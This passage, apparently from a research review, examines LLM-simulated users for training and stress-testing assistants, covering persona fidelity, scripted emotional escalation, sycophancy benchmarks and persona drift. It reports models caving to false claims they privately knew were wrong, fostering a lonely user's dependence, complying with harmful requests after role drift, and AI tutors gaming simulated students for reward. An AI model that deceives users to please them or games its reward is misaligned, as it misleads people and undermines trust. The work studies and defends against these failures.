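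The mental state had a modest effect. A judge model rated how specific the user's messages were to the persona, on a scale from 1 to 5. The full simulator and a plain version with neither the state nor the controller both started at about 3.3. By turn 20, the full simulator scored 3.40, a version with the state but no controller scored 3.35, and the plain version scored 3.20. The difference between the full and plain versions was largest for the user's goals and close to zero for identity and communication style, so the mental state seems to keep the simulated user pursuing something specific without making them talk more like a specific person.

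### What models learned from Mind2Dialogue

Wang and colleagues generated their corpus from 289 personas, using GPT-4o-mini as both the simulated user and the Oracle. The 6,330 conversations they analysed average about ten user messages each. Their training set had 8,244 examples, made up of 3,312 dialogues and 4,932 questions about the simulated users. Of these questions, 2,052 were multiple-choice, 1,442 were open-ended questions about preferences and 1,438 required the model to classify preferences.

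They trained three small models and tested them on existing benchmarks. PrefEval tests whether a model respects a preference the user revealed earlier in the conversation. In PersonaMem, the model chooses the reply that best fits a user's history. ToMi and BigToM use stories to test whether a model can track what a character knows and predict what they will do. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training.

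| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, written replies | 23.4 → 56.8 | 24.5 → 65.4 | 52.5 → 79.1 |
| PersonaMem-v1, multiple choice | 49.9 → 56.4 | 42.1 → 48.4 | 37.2 → 42.8 |
| PersonaMem-v2, multiple choice | 32.0 → 42.0 | 23.9 → 37.5 | 30.1 → 40.3 |
| ToMi | 80.5 → 82.3 | 63.6 → 70.6 | 78.1 → 80.3 |
| BigToM, beliefs | 31.0 → 44.0 | 18.5 → 43.3 | 30.2 → 22.0 |
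| BigToM, actions | 23.5 → 31.0 | 39.5 → 57.3 | 59.2 → 52.2 |

The large PrefEval gains came from the simulated dialogues. Llama reached 66.0% when trained on the dialogues alone and 22.7%, slightly below its starting point, when trained on the questions alone. On multiple-choice PersonaMem-v2, the questions helped more. Training on dialogues alone moved Llama from 23.9% to 24.8%, while training on questions alone raised it to 38.6%, probably because some of the training questions have the same four-option format as the test.

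GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the training data, scored only 21.1% on PrefEval, far below all three students. The students must have learned from how it used extra information about the user, since its ordinary behaviour would have taught them little. But the Oracle saw both the persona and the changing mental state, and no student was trained on dialogues from an Oracle that saw only the persona, so the mental state may have contributed a lot or almost nothing. Wang and colleagues also did not test the students in long conversations with real people.

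### Imitating real people's posts

Sampled personas describe people who don't exist, but *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) modelled its simulated users on real people. The aim was to study whether long conversations with AI intensify delusional language, and running that experiment on people vulnerable to delusions could harm them.

The study used posts from 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in Reddit communities about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feeling unreal. The comparison group was people who did not post about mental health, matched on how much they posted and how they wrote. To simulate each person, GPT-5-nano received five of their posts and an instruction to reply in their style, in one to three sentences. Each simulated user then had 34-turn conversations with GPT-5, a Llama model and a Qwen model.

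A classifier scored the messages from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. With all three assistants, the scores rose over the conversation for simulated users from the first group and stayed flat or fell for the comparison group.

Shimgekar and colleagues checked the simulated users' fidelity by comparing their messages with real posts, using a dictionary that sorts words into 74 psychological and grammatical categories. The correlation was 0.75 to 0.80 with posts by the person being simulated, and 0.61 to 0.70 with posts by a random person from the same matched group. The simulator reproduced some of each person's individual style, but most of the similarity remained when the posts came from someone else.

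A match in style does little to support the main finding, which depends on whether a person takes up the assistant's speculation, argues with it or closes the window. The posts can't show this, because people wrote them for other Reddit users in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Five posts also tell us little about a person. If all five describe symptoms, the simulated user has little else to talk about.

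Another experiment in the study adds to this doubt. When the researchers gave the assistant the user's current score at every turn, the assistant became more cautious and the scores fell. The simulated users had followed the assistant's lead in both directions, but a real person with a firmly held delusion might be much harder to calm. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that simplified personas and feedback between the two models may have influenced the trends. They fairly describe the conversations as stress tests that can reveal possible risks.

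### Do personas govern conduct?

*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tests whether a persona changes what a model does when the task doesn't mention the relevant trait. The model gets a profile with hundreds of attributes, such as being vegan, and then an everyday errand, such as ordering dinner. In this example, the model passes if the meal contains no animal products.

The benchmark has 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits. Many errands appear in several settings: a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop program. In the chat version, the model plays a user who asks an assistant for dinner ideas, and the assistant makes tempting suggestions, such as a single night of salmon. Code decides about four-fifths of the checks from the order, the file or the selected option, and a judge model decides the rest. At least 1,172 tasks score several traits together, although Huang and colleagues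 describe the design as testing one trait at a time.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that six of the 20 tested models passed in full.

| Model | All tasks | One trait | Several traits | Questionnaire | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.7 | 86.7 | 82.8 | 88.3 | 79.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.9 | 85.0 | 80.9 | 84.3 | 79.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 80.7 |
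| Claude Opus 5 | 74.9 | 85.4 | 64.7 | 85.1 | 61.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 59.8 | 74.4 | 45.7 | 68.3 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50.5 | 64.8 | 36.4 | 68.7 | 42.0 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that high-fidelity user simulation is already attainable, and the best models' results partly support this. Without a reminder, these models found the relevant trait among hundreds of others and acted on it more than 80% of the time. Such results would be hard to get if the persona affected only style. They also need not be expensive, since Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about 9 cents per task, roughly a tenth as much as GPT-6 Astra.

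One reason for scepticism is that models often passed an errand in one setting and failed it in another. Huang and colleagues ran six OpenAI models on 140 single-trait errands that exist in all four settings. GPT-6 Astra passed between 80.0% and 89.3% of the errands in each setting, but only 64.3% in all four. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest model on this measure, passed 37.9% in all four, despite passing 85.7% of the questionnaires. A simulated user may therefore match its persona in a questionnaire but not when it has to do something.

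Part of that drop is expected, because each added setting is another chance to fail. If Astra's failures in the four settings were independent, it would pass all four only 52% of the time, but it passed 64.3%. Random variation between runs also contributes. When the researchers ran two other models three times each, pairs of runs agreed on 74% to 92% of tasks, depending on the model and the setting. Having more chances to fail also lowers scores on tasks with several traits. GPT-6 Luna passes 74.4% of single-trait checks, so it would pass three independent ones together 41% of the time, and it scored 45.7%. The scores therefore don't show that holding several traits at once is harder than holding each separately.

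The chat results are more worrying for generating training dialogues, because chat is the setting closest to a simulated conversation. Chat was the lowest-scoring setting for 15 of the 20 models. The median score for food traits was 81.2% in questionnaires but 49.3% in chat, and for sports traits it fell from 66.7% to 34.4%. The score for traits about values was similar in both settings, at 86.2% in questionnaires and 87.8% in chat. Simulated users appear to keep their values under pressure but give up their preferences when the assistant suggests something else. The strongest models may have largely overcome this problem. On the matched errands, Astra did as well in chat as in questionnaires, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 15.7 points lower in chat.

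The favourable reading therefore holds for the best models of late 2026 and for traits that imply a clear choice. It doesn't extend to the simulators behind the datasets described above, which used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and other models that Huang and colleagues did not test. The weaker models in the benchmark did much worse than the best ones, so a developer cannot assume that a cheap simulator acts on its persona. The chats are also short, with at most four turns in the coding tasks, so they don't show whether a simulator still acts on its persona at turn 30.

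Adherence is a limited measure of realism because the benchmark checks whether a model's choices match a written profile but has no data on what real people with that profile would choose. Someone who distrusts social media may still install a photo-sharing app to see pictures of a grandchild, but a simulated user who did so would fail. A model that scored 100% would follow its profile perfectly, which is useful for controlling a simulation but may make the simulated users more consistent than real people.

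### Stereotyped groups

A simulator given a person's age, job and city has to fill in the rest from what it associates with such people. It may stereotype them by giving them a trait merely because of their group, or flatten the group by making its members more alike than they are. Wang and colleagues warn that synthetic personas and mental states can encode stereotypes, but they did not test for demographic bias. The other three studies measured different things, so the evidence on stereotyping comes from their prompts and designs.

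Some of those prompts encourage stereotyping. Luo and Laban's fields don't include gender, but the crafter's prompt requires one, so the model has to choose a gender for each nurse and engineer. The validator's prompt gives an 18-year-old asking about elderly care as an example of an implausible persona, although some teenagers care for a grandparent. A check like this removes nonsensical personas, but it can also remove the unusual ones that would make the dataset less stereotyped.

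*Mind2Dialogue* ties some of its users' concerns to their age. The prompt for its "lifelong" scenarios tells the model to place the persona in one of the psychologist Erik Erikson's stages of life, such as integrity versus despair in old age, and to build at least two scenarios around that stage's tension. For creative projects, it specifies a question about legacy if the persona is older and about permission if the persona is younger. Real people can worry about legacy or permission at any age. If simulated users rarely have the concern assigned to the other age group, a student model that has to guess an unstated concern will learn to guess it from the user's age.

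Developers could test for stereotypes by changing only a persona's age or gender and checking whether the simulated user's requests, patience or knowledge change when they shouldn't. They could test for flattening by comparing how much simulated members of a group differ from one another with how much real members do. Luo and Laban's dataset labels each persona's attributes, which would help measure the differences among simulated users. Measuring the differences among real people requires conversations from people whose backgrounds are known, and collecting those raises the privacy problems that simulated users were meant to avoid.

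## Scripting the simulated user to escalate

Scripted escalation raises the simulated user's pressure, distress or hostility in planned stages. Unlike a persona, a script can set when the difficult part of a conversation comes.

A conversation escalates when each stage makes it harder for the assistant to give the reply the developer wants. Repeating a request or insulting the assistant in every message isn't enough, because the assistant faces the same problem each time. A user who grows dependent on the assistant can escalate without hostility, by becoming more affectionate.

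A justified correction is easy to mistake for escalation. Someone who has pointed out the same real error three times will probably sound sharper each time. The right reply is to fix the error. Tone may not distinguish this person from someone who is wrong, so the script has to record who is right.

The pressure can take several forms. A user can become more distressed over an evening or come to rely on the assistant for company. A user can also become more convinced of a false belief with every reply that fails to challenge it. Some users just keep insisting that the assistant agree with them.

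### Pacing the user's emotions

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an escalating simulator in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* to test chatbots, not to train them. They took 298 conversations from ProsocialDialog, a public dataset about ethically questionable behaviour, and used GPT-4o to extract a persona from each. The persona covers the user's background, emotional vocabulary, habits such as avoidance or provocation, attitude to the assistant, stance on responsibility, and probable goal. One user, for example, argues that a single vase doesn't matter because shops are rich.

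In pilot runs with only a persona, some simulated users became hostile at once and others stayed emotionally flat. The likely reason is that a persona is the same at every turn. If it lists hostility as a habit, the simulator has as much reason to be hostile in the first message as in the last, and if it doesn't, nothing pushes the mood to change. Deng and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their remedy fits it. They added an instruction that changes as the conversation goes on:

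e_t = f(t / T)

Here t is the current turn, T is the planned length of the conversation, and f is the emotion-pacing function, which picks one of five strategies as e_t. At each turn, the simulator's prompt contains the persona, the conversation so far, the turn number and e_t. Because f depends on the fraction of the conversation completed, the same five phases fit a conversation of any length. The last two columns of the table apply the rule to a dialogue of six turns, the length used in the study's emotion analysis, and to one of 40.

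| Fraction completed | Strategy for the simulated user | Turns, if T = 6 | Turns, if T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Introduce a morally complex situation, with mild detachment or confusion | 1 | 1–7 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Pass judgement and start to step back from responsibility | 2 | 8–15 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Raise the emotion with blame, disdain or frustration | 3 | 16–23 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Challenge the assistant directly and justify doing nothing | 4 | 24–31 |
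| 0.8 to 1 | Restate the position with finality, tired or morally disengaged | 5–6 | 32–40 |

An emotion classifier showed that the simulator followed the plan. With pacing, anger and disgust peaked around turns 3 and 4, and neutral messages became more common in turns 5 and 6. Without pacing, the averages barely changed. This doesn't show that real people escalate in the same way, because the plan calls for disdain in the third phase and the classifier then detects it. Deng and colleagues also based the phases on patterns in their pilot simulations, not on real users.

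They then ran five chatbots through all 298 scenarios with and without pacing, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for breakdowns, such as repeating a refusal word for word or agreeing that the harm was trivial. Pacing raised the share of dialogues with at least one breakdown from 64.4% to 76.9% for GPT-4o and from 78.9% to 90.9% for Llama 3 8B. The other three chatbots broke down in over 90% of dialogues even without pacing, which left little room for an increase.

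The differences in breakdown rates are more informative than the rates themselves, because the five chatbots are now old and the definition of a breakdown is so broad that it covered 84% of unpaced dialogues in benign scenarios. Human coders approved 92% of a sample of the labels, though they often disagreed about which ones were faulty. The result still supports pacing as a way to expose failures that a persona alone would miss, at least in chatbots that are fairly stable to begin with.

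### A script for growing dependence

The phases above suit a user who is dodging responsibility, but the same timing can be used for other content. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes test conversations with a user who grows attached to the assistant and withdraws from other people. Late in one, the model Qwen 3 32B told the user "I will be with you forever" and did not encourage contact with anyone else.

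The script below targets that failure. The user is a 34-year-old man who has moved to a new city for work. His sister phones him, and a colleague has invited him to lunch.

| Turns | What the user does | The reply wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Asks for a cheap meal for one and help with a message to his new team. Mentions that his evenings are quiet. | Do the task well. Respond to the remark about his evenings in a sentence, without turning the chat into counselling. |
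| 8–15 | Comes back to talk about his day. Finds the assistant easier to talk to than his colleagues. | Take an interest and ask about the people he mentions. Don't claim to have missed him. |
| 16–23 | Has skipped the lunch to keep chatting. Wants the assistant to decide whether he should return his sister's call. | Help him think about the call but leave the decision to him. Tell him plainly that the lunch was worth going to, and ask what made it hard. |
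| 24–31 | Wants a promise that the assistant will always be there and understands him better than anyone. Calls it cold when it won't promise. | Make no such promise and be honest about being an AI. Stay warm, acknowledge that this hurts, and find new words each time he asks. |
| 32–40 | Has told his sister to stop calling. Sounds calm and tired, and writes that he doesn't need anyone else. | Treat the calm as a warning sign. Ask directly whether he is thinking of harming himself, and encourage him to contact a particular person now. Give details of crisis support if he may be in danger. |

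The assistant's character is the same in all five rows, but its behaviour changes a lot. It would be alarming if it opened as directly as it speaks in the last row, and it would miss the danger if it kept the first row's light touch until the end. Developers also shouldn't measure escalation by anger alone, because an emotion classifier would probably score the messages in the last stage as neutral.

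Deciding what the assistant should write is the hardest part. Lu and colleagues explicitly leave open how a model should respond to a vulnerable user. A developer would need clinicians to check at least the last two rows.

With fixed timing, this user is as unresponsive as any scripted one. He will cut off his sister at turn 32 even if the assistant persuaded him at turn 18 to have lunch with his colleague. The user never recovers in these conversations, and in reinforcement learning a good reply leads to the same next stage as a bad one. A developer could instead advance the script only when a reply encourages his dependence, and move it back when a reply helps. A good assistant would then rarely reach the last stage, so some conversations should keep the fixed timing to give it practice there.

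### Which conversations move the assistant's character

Lu and colleagues also measured which subjects pull a model away from its usual character, which can help a developer decide what to put in a script. They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, while the researchers recorded its internal activity. They then computed a direction they call the Assistant Axis:

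v = (average activity as the default assistant) − (average activity in the other roles)

Projecting the model's activations during a reply onto v gives a number that is high when the model is close to its default assistant persona and falls as the model drifts away from it.

For each of four domains, the researchers wrote five user personas and had a model suggest 20 topics per persona, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user simulator. The three assistants drifted slightly in conversations about coding and writing but stayed in their normal range. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness.

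The pattern appeared with all three simulators, so it isn't specific to one of them. But they were all role-playing simulators and may be unrealistic in the same ways. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the study with people.

The content of the user's latest message seems to matter more than the number of turns. An embedding of that message predicted much of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but little of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Some of that accuracy may come from the embedding capturing the domain, since a message about grief rarely appears in a coding session. The result still agrees with Ding and colleagues' finding that in real coding sessions the shift came early and further turns added little.

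Messages caused drift when they disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, or asked it to write in a particular literary voice. Practical questions, editing and well-defined tasks kept it in character. A script can therefore interrupt the escalation by accident. If the lonely man asks for a recipe at turn 28, the assistant's next reply will probably sound like its usual self, regardless of the earlier messages.

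Drift can be appropriate, since a reply to a grieving person ought to differ from a code review, but a separate experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that it raises the risk of a model complying with harmful requests. They had models answer one question in an assigned role, then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the models complied (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude). Models whose first reply was near the assistant end almost never complied. The role also mattered, as models playing a demon complied more often than models playing an angel, though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

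### How long the pressure has to last

Pressure to agree is easier to score than dependence because the right answer is known. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 5 to play a user who is confident but mistaken, for example in believing that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The user writes one sentence per turn, never concedes, and must make a new argument every turn. The user persists for up to 25 turns but does not escalate in stages. The test uses 100 questions that assume a false fact and 100 that assume a stereotype.

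A judge model, also Claude Sonnet 5, recorded a collapse when the assistant asserted the false claim as a general truth in its own voice. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled turns. The table shows the percentage of conversations that had collapsed by a given turn.

| Model | False facts, turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
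| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The false-fact figures include two to eight questions per model where the first answer already lacked the correct fact. Even so, a test that stopped at turn 5 would have missed most of GPT-5.6 Terra's collapses.

These rates can only rise with the number of turns, because a collapsed conversation stays in the count. The share of surviving conversations that collapse in each block of five turns is a better measure of whether pressure builds up. For GPT-5.6 Terra on false facts, that share is 25%, 27%, 15%, 11% and 17% in successive blocks. For all four models, the share was lower in every block after turn 10 than in turns 6 to 10. This doesn't show that the models became firmer, because the surviving questions are probably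 the easier ones. But it suggests that a developer collecting such failures would find more by running ten turns on many questions than 25 turns on a few.

Tang and colleagues found that simulated users who could respond to the assistant made DeepSeek V4 Pro collapse on the false facts more often than prewritten messages did. Prewritten messages from an earlier benchmark produced collapse in 20% of conversations by turn 5. A simulator limited to that benchmark's four strategies, but free to respond to the assistant, reached 33%, and one with a menu of 24 tactics reached 50%. A script that sets the stage of escalation and leaves the wording to the simulator therefore seems better than a list of prewritten messages, although the evidence covers only 100 questions and one assistant.

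The assistant's position also weakened more often on turns with an emotional appeal (44.3%) than on turns with appeals to credibility (25.6%), plain disagreement (21.6%) or fallacious arguments (20.0%). The simulator chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when the assistant was already wavering.

Collapse often happened without any loss of knowledge. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in at turn 12 even though it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. Across the models whose reasoning was available, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the collapses examined. Training against this failure would have to teach the assistant to state what it has already worked out. Teaching it more facts alone won't do that.

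### What training on pressure achieves

In *Sycophancy under Pressure*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a method called Pressure-Tune to train small models to withstand a single wrong objection. Each of the 11,190 training dialogues starts with a multiple-choice science question and the correct answer. The user then objects and proposes a wrong option. The target reply explains why that option is wrong and repeats the original answer. GPT-o3 wrote the explanations with the correct answer in its prompt, so it did not have to resist the pressure unaided.

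The researchers tested the models on new questions from the same collection, again with one objection. The resistance rate is the percentage of conversations in which the model did not adopt the wrong answer the user proposed.

| Model | Accuracy without pressure, before → after | Resistance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 81.2 → 82.3 | 29.6 → 85.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.8 → 89.6 | 1.5 → 54.6 |
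| Llama 3 8B | 79.3 → 80.5 | 0.7 → 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 → 76.8 | 6.4 → 82.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.0 → 76.2 | 5.8 → 33.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 85.2 → 85.2 | 48.3 → 95.7 |

These are large gains from a simple script, and only Llama 3.1 8B lost much accuracy. Resistance also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of science questions. Adjusting only selected parts of the model instead raised Qwen 2.5 7B's resistance further, to 81.1%, but cut its accuracy to 67.8%.

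The results don't show that the trained models would keep resisting objections through a long conversation. Every training and test dialogue ends after one objection. GPT-5.6 Terra, a much stronger model, gave way on 25 of the false-fact questions by turn 5 and on 40 more after that. Deng and colleagues recommend training on whole sequences, so that an assistant learns to notice when a user's stance is shifting, but they did not train a model. Multiple-choice questions also give no practice with distress or dependence, where the assistant has no single correct option to defend.

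### When the user is right

In every Pressure-Tune dialogue, the assistant is right and the user is wrong, so a model could satisfy much of this training by learning never to change its answer. In both test conditions, the user proposes a wrong answer, and keeping the first answer counts as resistance even if that answer was also wrong. A model that never changed its answer would therefore have a resistance rate of 100%. Zhang and colleagues claim that their method keeps the model responsive to valid feedback, but neither condition includes a valid correction.

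Tang and colleagues also test only users who are wrong, which can make an unresponsive model look resistant to pressure. Olmo 3 7B Base collapsed on 8% of the stereotype questions, a lower rate than any of the commercial models, but it often repeated the same reply whatever the user wrote. The researchers excluded it from their further analysis for this reason.

An assistant trained only on wrongful pressure may therefore refuse valid corrections or treat ordinary messages as attempts to manipulate it. With the dependence script, it might treat every lonely person as a patient and answer a remark about a quiet evening with a warning about isolation. This risk is the main objection to scripted escalation, and the studies of training and pressure described here neither confirm it nor rule it out.

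Developers can add control dialogues that look like the escalating ones but call for a different reply. For a factual question, they can plant a wrong first answer and have the user propose the right one, in the same words and tone that a mistaken user would use. If the user is right in half of the dialogues, an assistant that always keeps its answer or always changes it will fail half the time, so it has to check the claim to do better. A few dialogues in which both the first answer and the proposed one are wrong would teach it to reconsider without just accepting the user's suggestion.

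Emotional scripts need controls as well. The man in the new city could have the same quiet evenings and chat for 40 turns, but also go to the lunch and phone his sister. The assistant should then chat normally, without warnings. Another user could grow angrier because the assistant keeps ignoring an instruction. The assistant should then apologise once and follow the instruction. Most real users are never in crisis, so these controls should probably outnumber the escalating dialogues.

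Neutral turns are a further kind of control, and Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, show why they matter. They gave 741 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training) short moral accounts, such as one about a person who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They planted the assistant's verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then stated the opposite opinion, challenged the verdict without naming another, or remarked only that they had been looking at the question again. Their measure of yielding is:

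capitulation = (rate of changed verdicts after an opposing opinion) − (rate after the neutral remark)

At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first stage of pretraining, capitulation was 0.24 and the model changed its verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark. It therefore changed about 70% of its verdicts when the user disagreed, but most of those changes can't be attributed to the disagreement. A developer who left out the neutral turn would mistake this instability for a response to pressure. In training data, neutral turns could also teach the assistant that a second message doesn't by itself suggest that its first answer was wrong.

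Huang and Cai planted both verdicts for every account, so their measure counts a change whether the model abandons a correct verdict or fixes a wrong one. Low capitulation could therefore mean good judgement or stubbornness. To distinguish them, a developer can use questions with known answers and report separately how often the assistant gives up correct answers and how often it accepts valid corrections. An assistant that has learned to check claims should do the first rarely and the second often. The study measured existing models and did not train any with control dialogues, so it supports the design of the controls but doesn't show that they prevent over-resistance.

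Its other results can help decide where to aim the scripts. Most of the models already yielded to pressure before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training typically changed the average by only about 0.11, in either direction, but it largely determined which questions a model yielded on. On the peanut account, for example, the opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own assistant, although both are built on Llama 3.1 8B.

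A developer therefore can't rely on a list of weak points from a related model. Huang and Cai identified the 20% of questions on which the final Tülu 3 70B model was most sensitive to pressure. A list made from the model's previous training stage was 90% correct, while one made from another assistant with the same base model was 50% correct, compared with 20% by chance. A developer could first test the current checkpoint in this way, then write an escalating dialogue and a control for each situation in which it gives in to pressure.

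## How a simulated user loses its role

An escalating dialogue and its control are useful only if the simulated user behaves as planned. Each transcript has labels for the persona, the intent and any script, which developers use to select and balance training data. If the simulator stops playing its part halfway through, the labels no longer describe the conversation.

### Four ways to fall out of role

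Take the tired nurse who types short messages, distrusts long answers and wants her rental deposit back.

A simulated user may stop following its persona. For example, one playing someone who distrusts long answers might respond to a nine-point plan with, "Thank you for such a thorough breakdown! Could you expand on each point?" The transcript is still labeled with the original persona, so an assistant trained on it learns that people who distrust long answers like nine-point plans.

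The simulated user may contradict herself. Early on she writes that nobody made an inventory of the flat. When the assistant later asks what evidence she has, she answers, "The inventory we both signed." Both messages fit her persona, which doesn't mention an inventory. If the assistant accepts the signed inventory without comment, training on the transcript teaches a model to ignore what the user wrote earlier. Real users contradict themselves too, so the transcript is still useful if the assistant asks which version is right.

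The simulated user may start acting as the assistant. For example, when the assistant asks whether she has photos of the flat, she replies, "Photos are a great place to start. Sort them by room, and I can help you draft a letter." This does the most direct damage in supervised fine-tuning, because the assistant has to reply to someone who is helping it. In an example from Luo and Laban, a simulated client who is worried about investments starts giving advice in its second message and later writes, "I'm here for you". The other model thanks it for the support, and an assistant trained on that reply would learn to thank users for comforting it.

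She may also echo the assistant. For example, she has insisted on going to court, the assistant mentions that mediation costs less, and she replies, "Mediation costs less and is less adversarial. It's worth weighing both options." The transcript is labelled as a disagreement but no longer contains one, and the assistant seems to have persuaded her with one remark. Reinforcement learning can exploit users like this. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) cites earlier work on training AI teachers, in which simulated students were readily talked into a learning style that was easier to teach, so the teachers could earn more reward without teaching better.

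A simulated user that echoes its partner and one that falls back on assistant habits look alike when the partner is an assistant. A developer can tell them apart by changing the partner. If the partner is a gruff landlord, the echoing user turns gruff, while the one with assistant habits stays helpful. Luo and Laban class their investment example as echoing, but the client's partner had instructions not to be overly supportive, so the client's line "I'm here for you" probably came from its own training.

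These failures are common when two models talk. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between AI agents and found echoing rates as high as 70%, depending on the model and the subject. Echoing appeared as conversations went past about seven turns per agent. Advanced reasoning models still echoed in 32.8% of conversations, and more reasoning effort didn't help.

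### A fading prompt

One proposed cause is that the persona, given in the system prompt at the start, loses influence as the history grows. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as to reply in French or to be joyful. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to score how well the reply followed the instruction, for instance by detecting French. In a set of 200 conversations, the tested copy gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's.

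The researchers then examined attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The share of attention on the system prompt is:

π(t) = Σ α_{t,i}, summed over the tokens i of the system prompt

Here α_{t,i} is the weight on token i when the model writes token t. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, this share stayed nearly level within each reply but dropped sharply between turns.

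Li and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that the drop and the drift occur together. They then raised the share of attention on the instruction by replacing π with π^k, where k lies between 0 and 1. At k = 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.20. The 70B model then followed its instruction better but scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. This is better evidence than the correlation that the drop causes the drift, but it isn't conclusive, because extra attention could strengthen an instruction whatever had weakened it.

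A fading prompt also can't explain every change. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret, and found that larger models drifted more. The models in that experiment had no assigned identity, so the prompt contained no persona that could fade.

### Assistant training showing through

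Another explanation is that a model trained to be helpful goes back to being helpful. Jeong and colleagues had a model reflect on 720 real dialogues, once as the user and once as the assistant. They calculated their user direction by subtracting the model's average internal activity in the assistant role from its average in the user role. This direction points away from most of the 20 assistant traits they measured, and furthest from "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative", though the relationships are modest.

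Changing activity along this direction changes how the model writes. When the model was not told to act as a user, its requests scored 1.51 out of 5 for user-like style. Adding the direction raised the score to 3.76, and subtracting it lowered the score to 1.05. This is good causal evidence that the direction affects style, but it comes mainly from one 9-billion-parameter model, and a judge model did the scoring.

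In the test where user-role activity weakened over the conversation, the assistant's side followed a recorded conversation, so it could not adapt to the simulator. The weakening evidently doesn't depend on two models amplifying each other's slips, though Luo and Laban suggest that this can happen, and it may well make the weakening worse.

Steering a simulator towards the user role can also make it lose its persona. Jeong and colleagues generated each conversation at four strengths of steering, including none, and had a judge rank the versions by how clearly they expressed a feature of the user's profile. The judge most often ranked the unsteered version first and the most strongly steered version last. The steering direction represents users in general, so steering too strongly can obscure the particular user's traits.

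### Confused speaker labels

The third proposed cause is that the simulator misreads who wrote what when the labels in the history don't match its own side of the conversation. Luo and Laban call their remedy, the relative "self" and "partner" labels, egocentric context projection:

C_t^(i) = ((φ_i(s_1), c_1), …, (φ_i(s_t), c_t))

φ_i(s) = SELF if s = i, and PARTNER otherwise

Here s_k is the speaker of message k, c_k is its text, and C_t^(i) is the copy of the history that model i receives. Two messages from the nurse's conversation would look like this:

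| Text | Stored speaker | Simulator's copy | Assistant's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| My landlord kept my deposit. | Simulated user | SELF | PARTNER |
| Did he give a reason? | Assistant | PARTNER | SELF |

To measure the effect on persona drift, Luo and Laban ran an ablation with 50 personas, three conversations per persona and up to 20 messages in each conversation. Before the conversation and at set points during it, they asked the simulated user what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. The drift at turn t is:

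drift = 1 − cos(E(A_0), E(A_t))

A_0 is the answer before the conversation, A_t is the answer at turn t, and E turns an answer into an embedding. The score is 0 when the two embeddings point the same way and can in principle reach 2. The table shows how much the relative labels changed average drift when the same model wrote both sides.

| Model | Values | Coping with stress | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
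| GPT-4o-mini | −0.024 | −0.042 | −0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.036 | −0.031 | −0.006 |
| Qwen-Plus | −0.032 | −0.032 | −0.008 |

All the changes are in the right direction, though DeepSeek's result for motivation is indistinguishable from chance. The changes are also small, and only GPT-4o-mini's results for stress and motivation exceed half a standard deviation across conversations. The three conversations per persona add less evidence than they seem to, because the models ran at temperature 0, which makes repeated runs nearly identical.

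The effect on echoing was much larger. Human annotators found no echoing in conversations with the relative labels. A judge model still flagged 3% to 24% of them, but the annotators are more credible because the judge's reported accuracy on the standard history implies that it wrongly flagged about 15% of the conversations in which they found no echoing. The paper is inconsistent about whether annotators read every relabelled conversation or only the flagged ones, so they may have missed a few cases.

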